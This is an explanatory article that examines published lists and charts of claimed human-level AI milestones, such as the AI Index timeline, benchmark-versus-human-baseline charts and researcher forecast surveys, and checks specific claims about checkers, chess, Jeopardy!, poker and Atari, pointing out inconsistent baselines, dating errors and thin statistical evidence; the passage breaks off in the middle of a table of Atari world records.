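# Lists of Claimed Human-Level AI Milestones and How Reliable the Claims Are

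## The lists of human-level claims and how they are compiled

A human-level claim is a published statement that a computer system matched or exceeded people on a stated task. A famous one followed Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A less famous one, from 2017, was that a program classified images of skin cancer about as well as dermatologists do. Since 2017 several projects have collected such claims into lists and charts. The best known is the list of "human-level performance milestones" in the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report on artificial intelligence. Other projects plot test scores against a line that marks human performance, calculate how long computers took to get from beginner to champion level, or ask researchers to forecast which task computers will next do as well as people.

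The compilers write for policymakers, executives, journalists and the general public. Most of these readers will never read the papers behind an entry, so it matters how the compilers choose entries.

The human baseline is the measured or estimated human score that compilers set beside a system's score. Human parity is the claim that a system's results are indistinguishable from people's on the chosen measure. Superhuman means better than the best people at the stated task, though writers often use it for anything above the baseline, which may be an average. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It reaches saturation when the best systems all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Generalisation means maintaining performance when the task, data or conditions differ from those of training.

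### The AI Index list

The first AI Index appeared in 2017, as an offshoot of a long-running Stanford study of AI, and contained a timeline of human-level results. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) added four entries for a total of fifteen, so the original had eleven. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) brought the total to eighteen. The table below lists all eighteen, with the year printed beside each. The fourth column gives the human side of each comparison as described in the entry. The links for *Jeopardy!* and Atari come from the 2018 edition.

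| Year | Task | System | Human side of the comparison | Source linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Othello | BILL; Logistello | Top-ranked US player (1989); world champion (1997) | Research paper |
| 1995 | Checkers | Chinook | World champion | *AI Magazine* article |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue (IBM) | World champion | IBM history page |
| 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Watson (IBM) | Two former winners | TechRepublic story |
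| 2015 | 49 Atari games | Google DeepMind's learning system | "Human-level" in a majority of the games | *Nature* paper |
| 2016 | Object classification in ImageNet | None named | Human error of "about 5%" | Wikipedia |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Lee Sedol; later Ke Jie | *The Atlantic*, Wikipedia, DeepMind blog |
| 2017 | Skin cancer classification | Unnamed classifier | 21 dermatologists | *Nature* paper |
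| 2017 | Speech recognition on Switchboard | Microsoft; IBM | "Close range" of human parity | Both companies' blogs |
| 2017 | Poker | Libratus; DeepStack | Four top players; 11 professionals | Libratus paper, DeepStack site |
| 2017 | Ms. Pac-Man | Maluuba (Microsoft) | None; the game's maximum score | TechCrunch story |
| 2018 | Chinese–English translation | Microsoft | "Human-level quality"; no translators mentioned | Microsoft blog |
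| 2018 | Capture the Flag (Quake III) | DeepMind agent | Strong human players | DeepMind publication page |
| 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Amateur teams, with restrictions | OpenAI blog |
| 2018 | Prostate cancer grading | Google | US pathologists | Google AI blog |
| 2018 | Protein structure | AlphaFold (DeepMind) | None | DeepMind blog |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | One top professional | DeepMind blog |
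| 2019 | Diabetic retinopathy | Unnamed deep-learning system | Specialists | *npj Digital Medicine* paper |

Eleven of the eighteen are games.

The compilers described the original timeline as a record of circumstances in which AI "reached or beat human-level performance", but neither edition's introduction to the list adds a rule for deciding when that has happened. As a result, the standard in the fourth column varies between entries. In checkers and chess it was the world champion. In Dota 2 it was amateur teams, and the entry notes that OpenAI Five "is not yet superhuman" because it lost to professionals. The speech entry puts Microsoft and IBM close to parity but short of it. The Ms. Pac-Man entry gives a maximum score and no human player. The AlphaFold entry compares its accuracy only with earlier methods ("than before") and mentions no people, so it isn't a human-level claim under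 the compilers' definition.

A reader who counts the entries, or compares the numbers added in different years, is counting quite different kinds of things. This doesn't make the achievements less impressive, and AlphaFold may well be the most useful entry in the table.

The linked sources also vary in quality. Six entries link to a research paper or journal article: Othello, checkers, Atari, skin cancer, poker and diabetic retinopathy. Eight more link only to a page from the company that built the system. The remaining four link to press stories or Wikipedia, except Go, which links to both and to a DeepMind post. A reader who follows a company link gets the developer's own account of its success. That account can be accurate, and some of the posts describe work that the company also wrote up as a paper.

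Shoham and colleagues thanked Google, Microsoft and Bytedance for start-up funds, and their steering committee included Jack Clark of OpenAI. Nine of the eighteen entries name Google, its subsidiary DeepMind or Microsoft as a builder, and a tenth belongs to OpenAI. Nothing in either edition suggests that funding or committee membership influenced which results were listed, and these companies were producing many of the headline results of the period. But without a written rule for admission, an outsider cannot check whether it did.

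The lists also contain simple mistakes. The worst is the date for Othello, which both editions give as 1980. Nothing described in the entry happened that year. The program BILL beat the highest-ranked American player, Brian Rose, by 56 to 8 in 1989, and the program Logistello beat the reigning world champion in all six games of a match in 1997. The date probably comes from the phrase "in the 1980s" in the entry's opening sentence. The mistake matters because the list is a timeline, and the printed date puts Othello first, fifteen years before the next milestone. By the standard used for checkers and chess, a win over the world champion, Othello would come after checkers and in the same year as chess.

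There is a smaller error in the 2019 introduction, which mentions "two new achievements" when three entries are new: AlphaFold, AlphaStar and diabetic retinopathy. Perhaps the compilers counted only the two dated 2019 and forgot AlphaFold, which is dated 2018. They also changed the name of the 2018 edition's "Object Detection in ImageNet" entry to "Object Classification" without comment. The new name is better because the entry's error rates are for labelling a picture, not for finding the objects in it.

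In both years, the compilers put a warning directly above the list. They asked readers not to over-interpret the results, called the tasks "highly specific", and wrote that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". The last phrase means that a place on the list is no evidence either way about whether a system generalises.

The 2019 edition of the AI Index ends its chapter on technical performance by noting that many measures of progress exist because developers can already build systems that at least partly solve the task. It then raises the question of how to measure tasks on which there is no progress. The same problem applies to every list of human-level claims, because a list of successes leaves those tasks out.

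### Scores against a human line

Most lists record only that a milestone was reached, with little indication of how far above or below people the system performed or how fast it got there. A chart can show both, and the most reused chart of this kind was originally made to criticize benchmarks.

In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, a platform on which people keep adding new test questions as systems improve. To show the need for it, they plotted older benchmarks on which the best systems were overtaking the human score faster and faster. Kiela, Thrush and colleagues at Contextual AI (2023) redrew the figure in *Plotting Progress in AI* because the 2021 version had become "hopelessly outdated". The new figure concentrated on tests for language models. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was saturated in about a year, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in less. By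 2023 models still scored well below humans only on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because models did badly on them. Scientists and journalists had meanwhile taken up the figure as a quick demonstration that AI was accelerating. That is a fair use of it, but Kiela and colleagues drew the original to show that static tests become saturated, and a saturated test is a poor measure of acceleration.

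To put a dozen benchmarks on one chart, somebody has to convert them to a common scale. In the Contextual AI version, human performance sits at 0 and the starting point at −1. The data publisher Our World in Data adapted the chart and multiplied by a hundred, so that in Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) each benchmark starts at −100. For any test on which a higher score is better, the conversion is:

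**normalised score = 100 × (score − human) / (human − first system)**

The "first system" is a slight simplification, because Kiela and his co-authors used the best baseline that the benchmark's creators reported when they published it.

Suppose people score 90 on a test and a new model scores 93. If the first system scored 60, the original gap between it and people was 30 points, and the model's 3-point lead is plotted as 100 × 3/30, or +10. If the first system scored 80, the original gap was only 10 points, and the same 3-point lead is plotted as +30. The second chart shows a lead three times as large only because systems were better when the benchmark came out.

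So the height and steepness of a curve can't be compared well across benchmarks. When the first system scored close to the human score, each later point of progress appears as a big jump. The conversion doesn't change whether a curve crosses the human line, because a model that beats the human score lands above zero whatever the first system scored.

Whether a model crosses the human level depends instead on the human score, and a small change in that score can reverse the result. Suppose the first system still scores 60 and the model 93, but a more careful study puts people at 94. The model then drops from +10 to about −3, which no longer supports a human-level claim.

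(A technical wrinkle: the published formula divides by the absolute size of the original gap. That works for accuracy, but with an error rate, where lower is better, it would put the starting point at +1 and a better-than-human system below zero. Anyone who reuses the formula has to turn error rates into accuracies first. The version printed above gets the signs right in both cases.)

The chart shows each human score as a flat line with the same label, but the scores come from very different people. The AI Index of 2019 noted that its human score for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, represented "a single person annotating images". For SuperGLUE, researchers hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to redo a sample of each test. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, human scores fell well short of 100%, partly because people disagreed with one another,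 paraphrased the expected answer or misspelled it.

Our World in Data also changed the labels on the systems' side, replacing the names of its twelve benchmarks with names of abilities, which is understandable in a chart for the public. GLUE became "Language understanding", SuperGLUE "Nuanced language interpretation", and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short scene, "Predictive reasoning". A reader who sees a curve called "Language understanding" rise above the human line would naturally conclude that AI systems understand language better than people do. But Sam Bowman, whose group built both GLUE and SuperGLUE, said in the 2019 AI Index, when GLUE scores had already passed the human baseline, that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way." The chart's data stop in 2023.

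The AI Index itself has moved from a list to a chart. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), contains a figure covering eleven benchmarks that uses a simpler scale, showing the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline. In the example above, 93 against 90 becomes 103%. This removes the distortion caused by the first system's score but introduces another, because correct guesses count towards the percentage. On a multiple-choice test with four options and a human baseline of 80, blind guessing scores 31% of "human performance". The two scales can also give quite different impressions of the same result when it is below the human baseline. If people score 90 and the first system scored 60, a model that scores 75 is halfway to human level on the older scale and 83% of the way there on the newer one.

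As of early 2026, the chart showed the best models at or above the human baseline on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. During the preceding year, models had also reached or come close to the baseline on three harder tests: GPQA Diamond, MMMU and AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best accuracy was 93%, against 81.2% for expert validators. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and tables, the best model scored 88.2%, against 88.6% for the best human expert. Models remained below the baseline on OSWorld, which tests how well they operate a computer (66.3%, within six points of the human score), and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well they repair real software. Stanford HAI added that later releases may have surpassed these scores.

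The human baseline is no more uniform across benchmarks than it was in 2019. For GPQA it is the score of a group of validators, and for MMMU, the test with diagrams and tables, it is the score of the single best expert. A model could score above the human baseline on GPQA and below it on MMMU just because of this difference.

According to the chapter's overview, performance on SWE-bench rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", but the chapter's section on the benchmark gives a top score of 76.8% in February 2026. Both can be right if the overview's figures are percentages of a human baseline and the later score is the percentage of tasks solved. However, the overview doesn't make this clear, and the SWE-bench section never gives a human baseline. Anyone who quotes the overview will give the impression that AI had solved nearly all the tasks.

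Stanford HAI says it took scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures, and assumed that the results companies reported were accurate. Elsewhere in the chapter, it notes that independent testers sometimes get lower scores. It also reports error rates of up to 42% in well-known benchmarks, with the highest in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure may overstate the problem, because the chart behind it has "Precision@50" on its axis. This usually means the share of faulty questions among the fifty that a detection method ranks as most suspect, and the share among all questions would be lower.

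The choice of tests still favours those on which models do well. For example, the main chart has no curve for ClockBench, which the same chapter describes in a separate highlight box. On that test, people read analogue clocks correctly about 90% of the time, and the best model did so about 50% of the time.

### Grades, logs, crossing times and forecasts

Some compilers have tried to get away from the single human line. One volunteer-edited list on the web sorts tasks into five grades:

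- optimal: nobody could do better, as with noughts and crosses
- super-human: better than all people
- high-human: better than most people
- par-human: similar to most people
- sub-human: worse than most people

Grades improve on a yes or no because they distinguish beating the average player from beating the champion, and both from perfect play. But they go out of date, and volunteers update only some entries. Speech recognition is still in the lowest group, with the remark "nearly equal to human performance" and the date 2017, the year the AI Index entered it as a milestone. Several visual puzzles and tests of fluid intelligence have grades from 2020, before the current generation of models. Readers can easily mistake an old "sub-human" grade for a current one, so a graded list can understate progress as easily as the AI Index list can overstate it.

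The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compiled a log of measurements called *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*. Eckersley and Nasser built it as a public notebook with three levels. A *problem* is an ability worth having, such as recognising what a picture shows. A *metric* is one way to measure progress on a problem, usually a dataset. A *measurement* is a particular system's score on a particular date, with its source. They tagged problems by difficulty for people: "agi" for what most capable humans can do, "super" for what only the very best humans or human organisations can do, and "verysuper" for what neither can. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

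The ImageNet entry shows the advantage of a log. The AI Index list dates the milestone to 2016, with a human error of about 5% and a machine error under 3%. Eckersley and Nasser recorded the best competition entries one by one: 7.4% in August 2014, 3.57% in December 2015 and 2.99% in September 2016. The error rate fell below 5% in 2015, and the 2019 AI Index gives that year elsewhere in the same chapter. The list apparently used the year of the newest score instead of the year machines first passed the human level. With a log, anyone can catch this mistake, and can redate the milestone if the 5% figure turns out to be wrong. The notebook also keeps an April 2015 result of 4.58%, labeled "withdrawn". But a log has to be kept up to date, and the notebook's ImageNet results end in July 2017.

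The research project AI Impacts (2020) examined how long machines took to cross the range of human performance, because "human level" can mean anything from a beginner's ability to a world champion's. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the range at about 800 to 2882 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another; 2882 is the highest human rating on record. Computers played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to become superhuman. In Go, they took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), though exactly when they reached beginner level, sometime before 1987, is unclear. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level.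 In ImageNet classification, machines took 3 years to get from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. AI Impacts' index page, *Range of human performance*, also includes English draughts and diabetic retinopathy.

Machines may now cross the human range much faster than they used to, but these figures (49, 30, 21 and 3 years) don't establish that, because they cover different distances. The chess and Go figures run to superhuman play, the StarCraft figure stops at high professional play, and the ImageNet figure covers only the step from an untrained person to a trained one. The starting points are also uncertain. The StarCraft figure counts from 1998 because the game shipped with a computer opponent, but that opponent had access to information that an ordinary player lacks. The top of the human range moves too. AI Impacts suspected that the chess record of 2882 is partly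 due to computers, since the best players now learn from them.

For many tasks, nobody has the data. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to answer the same question for several areas but only partly succeeded, because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. A developer who wants to claim human-level performance has much more reason to test a program against a champion than against a beginner. As a result, the date when a machine finally beat the champion is usually on record, but the date when it passed the average person often isn't.

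The remaining kind of list is made up of forecasts. Since 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covered 39 tasks, including folding laundry, coding an entire payment-processing site from scratch, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after twenty minutes of play. Each respondent was given four tasks and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each, which produced around 250 sets of estimates per task. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For 35 of the 39 tasks, the average gave at least a 50% chance that machines would be able to do the task within ten years.

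In the survey, a task counts as achieved once it is "feasible", which means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This definition is sensible for forecasting ability, since laboratories leave plenty of possible things undone, but it makes forecasts hard to check, because a task can become feasible without anyone doing it. If no laboratory builds a laundry-folding robot, a judge has to decide whether one could have, and an enthusiast and a sceptic can disagree about that for years.

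A separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), replaced the test with "achieved and made public". A judge can then look for a dated announcement, but the answer also depends on what companies choose to attempt and publish, so a late date may reflect lack of interest rather than lack of ability. People who agree entirely about the technology can give different forecasts under the two wordings. The 2016 survey also asked some respondents for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, while the later one used 1, 5 and 10, and the descriptions of some milestones changed. A shift in the median date from one survey to the other is therefore weak evidence that researchers changed their minds.

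### How the caveats travelled

Nearly every compiler above attached a warning to their list, and the early history of the AI Index is a small example of what can happen to one. On the page for Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the summary of the section "Towards Human Performance" describes a short list of areas in which systems have made "significant progress towards matching or exceeding human performance" and a discussion of why such comparisons are difficult.

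The university's own news office covered the launch. *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* summarized the section on human performance by suggesting that "in some ways AI has already arrived", with chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go as examples. It also described object detection, question answering and skin cancer classification as "real-world applications" in which AI had excelled, although those results all came from fixed sets of test data.

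The story did keep a caveat. Its writer reported that computers lag considerably in the ability to generalise, and quoted Yoav Shoham, who had conceived the index, as saying that they still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. The caveat that the compilers printed above the list in 2018 and 2019 was instead that the results could not show whether a system generalises. That applies to a list of narrow results however good the machines become, whereas someone who absorbed only the news version would feel entitled to drop the caveat as soon as the machines improved.

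The compilers also loosened their own wording. When Shoham and colleagues introduced the 2018 edition, they described what had been areas of "progress towards" human performance as cases where AI "reached or beat" it, under the new heading "Human-Level Performance Milestones".

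## Matches against champions: checkers, chess, Jeopardy! and poker

Several of the early AI Index entries are matches that a machine or a named person won. A match result is not a measurement of playing strength, because the weaker side often wins a short match. How often this happens depends on the number of games, the share of draws and how much luck the game involves. The terms of the contest also matter, especially when they differ between contestants. In Jeopardy!, the human players pressed the buzzer with a thumb, while the machine used an electric plunger.

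### Checkers

Shoham and colleagues wrote that it was "not until 1995 that a checkers-playing program, Chinook, beat the world champion". No such match took place in 1995. Chinook beat a world champion in a private match in 1994, but he wasn't the player everyone wanted it to beat.

That player was Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who lost only a handful of games in four decades. Jonathan Schaeffer and his group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. In 1990 it came second to Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it a title match. The American and English federations refused to sanction one, so Tinsley resigned his title and agreed to play the computer anyway. The federations then hastily created a separate "man-machine" championship. Tinsley won the first match, in London in 1992, by four wins to two with 33 draws. (One of his four wins was a forfeit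 in a position that was actually drawn.)

The rematch began in Boston in August 1994, and the first six games were draws. Tinsley then asked to see a doctor, and the next day resigned the match and the title, citing his health. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. Under the rules, the title passed to Chinook. The organisers flew in Don Lafferty, whom Chinook's programmers considered the second-best human player, and he and Chinook won one game each and drew 18. In their second match, in Mississippi in January 1995, Chinook won one game and drew the other 31.

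The AI Index entry presumably refers to that last match, but Lafferty was not the human world champion. After Tinsley resigned, the official champion was Derek Oldbury, whom Chinook had beaten in a test match in April 1994, with three wins, nine draws and no losses. Oldbury agreed to keep the score secret so that Tinsley couldn't learn how strong the program had become. A corrected entry would give the year as 1994 and cite either the win over Oldbury or Tinsley's forfeit.

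None of these matches is strong evidence by itself. In a match with 31 draws and one win, a single game decides the result, and equal players are equally likely to win it. Even the 3–0 result against Oldbury would occur one time in eight between equal players, given three games with a winner. Chinook's ordinary record is more convincing. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and lost only one, because of a programming error. In 1992 it had lost 7 of 99. By 1995 it was very probably better than any living player, but nobody can tell from the games whether it was better than Tinsley. They drew all ten of their games in 1994, including four at that year's US championship.

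In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) accepted that the unfinished match had left the question open. They instead proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They described the game as "weakly" solved, meaning that they knew the result from the starting position and had a strategy that guarantees it. A strong solution would give the right result for every position that can arise, which was not feasible for a game with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

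The proof worked from both ends of the game:

- Backwards from the end, a program worked out whether each position with one piece on the board was a win, a loss or a draw, then each position with two pieces, and so on up to ten. This came to 39 trillion positions.
- Forwards from the start, other programs searched lines of play until they reached a position whose value was already known. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces come off the board quickly and most lines soon get there.

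The forward search didn't need to cover every line of play, because one reply that holds a move to a draw is enough to show that the move is no better than a draw. The researchers had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* quoted Schaeffer saying that nobody alive could ever win a game against the full program, though he allowed that a person who played perfectly might draw. That claim is much stronger than any match could support, and it needs no human baseline. But Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues pointed out that the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win when the opponent blunders. Chinook had a separate method for winning, which was to steer towards the drawn positions where a human was most likely to go wrong. All three of its wins against Oldbury came in games it had already announced as draws. The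 proof therefore guarantees only that the program won't lose, and the evidence that it beats people more often than a great human player would is still the record of its games.

### Chess

The chess entry, on Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov, is accurate but omits their February 1996 match, which Kasparov won 4–2 after losing the first game.

IBM changed the machine a good deal between the matches. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, told AI Business in *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that the team doubled its size and speed and built much more knowledge of good and bad positions into its special-purpose chips, so that Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks". In a technical account of the machine, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed its success to the chess chip, many processors searching in parallel, search extensions (looking further ahead along promising or dangerous lines),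 a complex function for scoring positions, and a database of grandmaster games. The new version examined roughly 200 million positions a second.

In May 1997 it won by 3½ to 2½. To see how much that score proves, suppose that two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, so that each wins a quarter. The points from one such game behave like the number of heads in two coin tosses, at half a point per head. A six-game match is then twelve tosses, and a player wins it by getting at least seven heads:

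**P(a given player wins) = ½ × (1 − 924/4096) ≈ 0.39**

Here 924 is the number of ways to get exactly six heads in twelve tosses, which ties the match. So a machine no better than Kasparov would have won by at least a point about 39% of the time. Even if Deep Blue had been slightly worse than Kasparov, with true chances in each game of 20% to win, 50% to draw and 30% to lose, it would still have won the match about 26% of the time. If equal players draw half their games, it takes about 190 games before a score of 55% is clearly more than luck.

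Adding the two matches together doesn't help. Kasparov leads 6½ to 5½ over the twelve games, but he played two rather different machines.

The games don't suggest a crushing defeat either. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes how Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. He missed at least one win in the fourth game, and many experts expected him to win the fifth. In the sixth he blundered on his seventh move, probably by playing two standard moves in the wrong order, and resigned after nineteen. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

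Schaeffer and Plaat objected to this sort of accounting. They argued that Deep Blue had played a magnificent second game and that most classic games contain flaws. They are right that the quality of the moves is evidence the score leaves out. The second game showed that the machine could play chess of the highest class, but not which player would have won more games out of a hundred.

Kasparov also did not play his normal chess. He chose openings he had rarely or never used, hoping to reach positions that computers handle badly, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought this was unwise. IBM had prepared in secret, while anyone could study Kasparov's games. A rematch might have corrected for some of this, but IBM retired Deep Blue within months.

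In 2002 and 2003, three chess matches between leading players and programs on commercially available computers ended in draws, so the best humans could still match such machines five or six years after Deep Blue's win. Programs then won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when one beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The 2006 match was the last major one between a top player and a program. Within a few years, programs on mobile phones were strong enough to beat the best players.

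This is far better evidence than the 1997 score because it doesn't depend on one machine or on one player's poor form that week. The AI Index gives the right year for the first match win over a world champion, but a date around 2005 is easier to defend for clear superiority over the best human players.

### Jeopardy!

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. In February 2011, IBM's Watson played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

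The AI Index entry gives the opponents and the $1 million prize, but not the terms of the match. Watson couldn't hear or see the clues, so it received each one as text when the clue appeared to its two opponents. The producers left out clues that relied on pictures or sound. At one point Watson repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because it couldn't hear him.

The buzzer mattered more. Contestants can't buzz until a light comes on when the host finishes reading, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second. Watson got an electronic signal at that moment and pressed a real buzzer with a mechanical plunger. Good human players can sometimes buzz faster than someone reacting to the light by anticipating the end of the host's sentence, which Watson couldn't do. But Watson was consistently and extremely fast whenever it had an answer ready.

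Faster buzzing alone can produce a lopsided score between equally knowledgeable contestants. Suppose that all three contestants know the answers to 85% of the clues, independently of one another. If they are equally quick, each gets to answer about a third of the clues. If one always buzzes first when it knows the answer, it gets 85% and the other two get about 7% each.

So Watson's winning margin doesn't show whether it knew more than Jennings and Rutter. It does show that Watson knew a lot, because a player who buzzes first and is right half the time makes no money on average. To win, Watson had to interpret clues full of puns and indirect references, find an answer within seconds, and judge whether to trust it. Its real achievement was doing this at a level no earlier machine had come close to.

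The final clue of each game tests knowledge without buzzer speed, because all three contestants write down an answer. On the first, in the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered Toronto and both humans correctly answered Chicago. All three got the second right. Two clues are far too few to rank the contestants, but these two give no evidence that Watson knew more.

In Watson's defence, speed has always been part of *Jeopardy!*. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, and his colleagues found from past games that Jennings got to answer an average of 62% of the clues during his long winning run in 2004. Nobody gets that share against two other contestants by knowledge alone. Luck is also a poor explanation for Watson's win, since by IBM's count it had won 71% of 55 practice games against strong former contestants, where three equal players would win a third each. The claim that Watson was better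 than the champions at *Jeopardy!* therefore holds up quite well, but it doesn't follow that Watson was better at answering questions.

### Poker

Luck is a much bigger problem in poker. Both programs on the AI Index list played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player has two hidden cards, shares five face-up cards with the opponent, and may bet any amount up to everything they have. Before each hand, one player must put in a "big blind" and the other a "small blind" of half that size. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 of these per hand, and professionals consider a lead of 50 substantial.

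A single hand can easily swing by dozens of big blinds, which buries an edge of that size. If the standard deviation of one hand is σ, the 95% margin of error on the average after n hands is about 1.96 × σ/√n. Turned round, this gives the number of hands before the margin shrinks to the size of the edge:

**n = (1.96 × σ / edge)²**

With σ at 15 big blinds, which is close to what Libratus's published results imply, the numbers are:

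| True edge (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 346,000 |
| 147 | about 40,000 |
| 492 | about 3,600 |

Libratus and DeepStack achieved the lower two edges. Halving the edge quadruples the number of hands needed to show which player is better, so one evening of poker is almost useless as a test.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. Before the match, the program computed a strategy for a simplified version of poker that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. When a hand reached its later stages, the program worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. Overnight, it added responses to bet sizes that its opponents had been using but the simplified version lacked.

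In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in this form of poker, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did. The organisers also mirrored the deals: the cards that Libratus held against one player went to a human in another room, against Libratus. That cancels much of the luck of the deal. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and finished ahead of all four players individually. Brown and Sandholm gave a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a program with no real edge would do this well about twice in 10,000 such matches. (The calculation treats hands as independent, which is only roughly true when people tire and change tactics.)

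The AI Index describes this match correctly but gets the number of DeepStack's opponents wrong. DeepStack, from a team led by the University of Alberta, played 33 professionals for a total of 44,852 hands in late 2016. The researchers asked each of them to play 3,000 hands, and only 11 finished. Shoham and colleagues write in the AI Index that DeepStack played 11 professionals "more than 3,000 games each".

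Unlike Libratus, DeepStack did not store a complete strategy. At each decision it looked a limited distance ahead, used a neural network to estimate the value of the situations beyond that point, and solved the resulting smaller problem.

It won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than four standard errors from zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the overall result. Individual results were another matter. The hands in these games swung more than Libratus's did, and after 3,000 of them the margin of error on one player's result was around 900, wider than the loss from folding every time. The researchers dealt with this by subtracting an estimate of the luck:

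**corrected result = chips won − sum of (value of what happened − average value of what could have happened)**

The sum covers every deal of the cards and every random choice DeepStack made. The researchers knew the probabilities in each case, so each bracket averages to zero and the correction can't favour either side. Poor estimates of value would only make it less effective. The corrected win rate was almost the same, at 486, but it was now more than 20 standard errors from zero. Without the correction, that precision would have taken roughly 25 times as many hands. DeepStack had beaten ten of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin. It was also ahead of the eleventh, but not by enough to rule out luck.

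DeepStack and Libratus never faced the same opponents, so DeepStack's win rate, though more than three times Libratus's, doesn't show that it was the stronger program. DeepStack's opponents lost about two-thirds as fast as someone who folds every hand, which is very poor for professionals. Two-thirds of them didn't finish their matches, and only the top three finishers could win a prize, the largest being $5,000. Libratus's four opponents were specialists playing for much more money. Both results rule out luck far more convincingly than Deep Blue's six games did, but Libratus's is better evidence for a claim about the best human players.

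## Video games: Atari, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Most Atari games have no opponent, so researchers compare a program's score with a person's, and the result depends heavily on whose score they choose. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, programs can play directly against people, but in the best-known matches the program received game information and gave commands through a different interface from the one its human opponents used.

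### Atari

In February 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a system that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case points in the game. DQN received only the screen pixels and the score. A neural network estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring, and DQN usually chose the move with the highest estimate. It also stored past moments of play and repeatedly trained on samples of them. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance got much worse when the researchers switched this replay off.

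The human baseline came from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. DeepMind averaged the scores. The tester couldn't pause, save or reload, and played without sound because DQN had none. These controls made the comparison fairer, but DQN had about 38 days' worth of play at each game, and two hours isn't long enough for most people to get very good at a video game.

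DeepMind put all the games on one scale, on which random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100:

**human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)**

The DQN paper counted a score of 75 or above as human-level. DQN reached that in 29 of the 49 games, a figure also reported in Papernotes' summary, *Nature DQN*. The AI Index's claim of human-level performance "in a majority of the games" is based on this count. The majority depends on the cut-off, because DQN equalled or beat the tester in only 23 games, just under half.

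The AI Index's example of a success is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Random play scores 1.7, the tester scored 31.8 and DQN averaged 401.2:

**100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) ≈ 1,327**

That looks far beyond any human. But the human record is 864, which is what a player gets for clearing both of the game's walls of bricks, and DQN's average was a little less than one wall is worth. With the record in place of the tester's score, the same play looks very different:

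**100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) ≈ 46**

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected world records for 58 Atari games. The table below uses their figures to show how good the tester was at six of them. (Their random and tester scores for Breakout differ slightly from DeepMind's, which makes almost no difference to the comparison with the record.)

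| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Tester, if random play is 0 and the record is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −16,268 | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92 |
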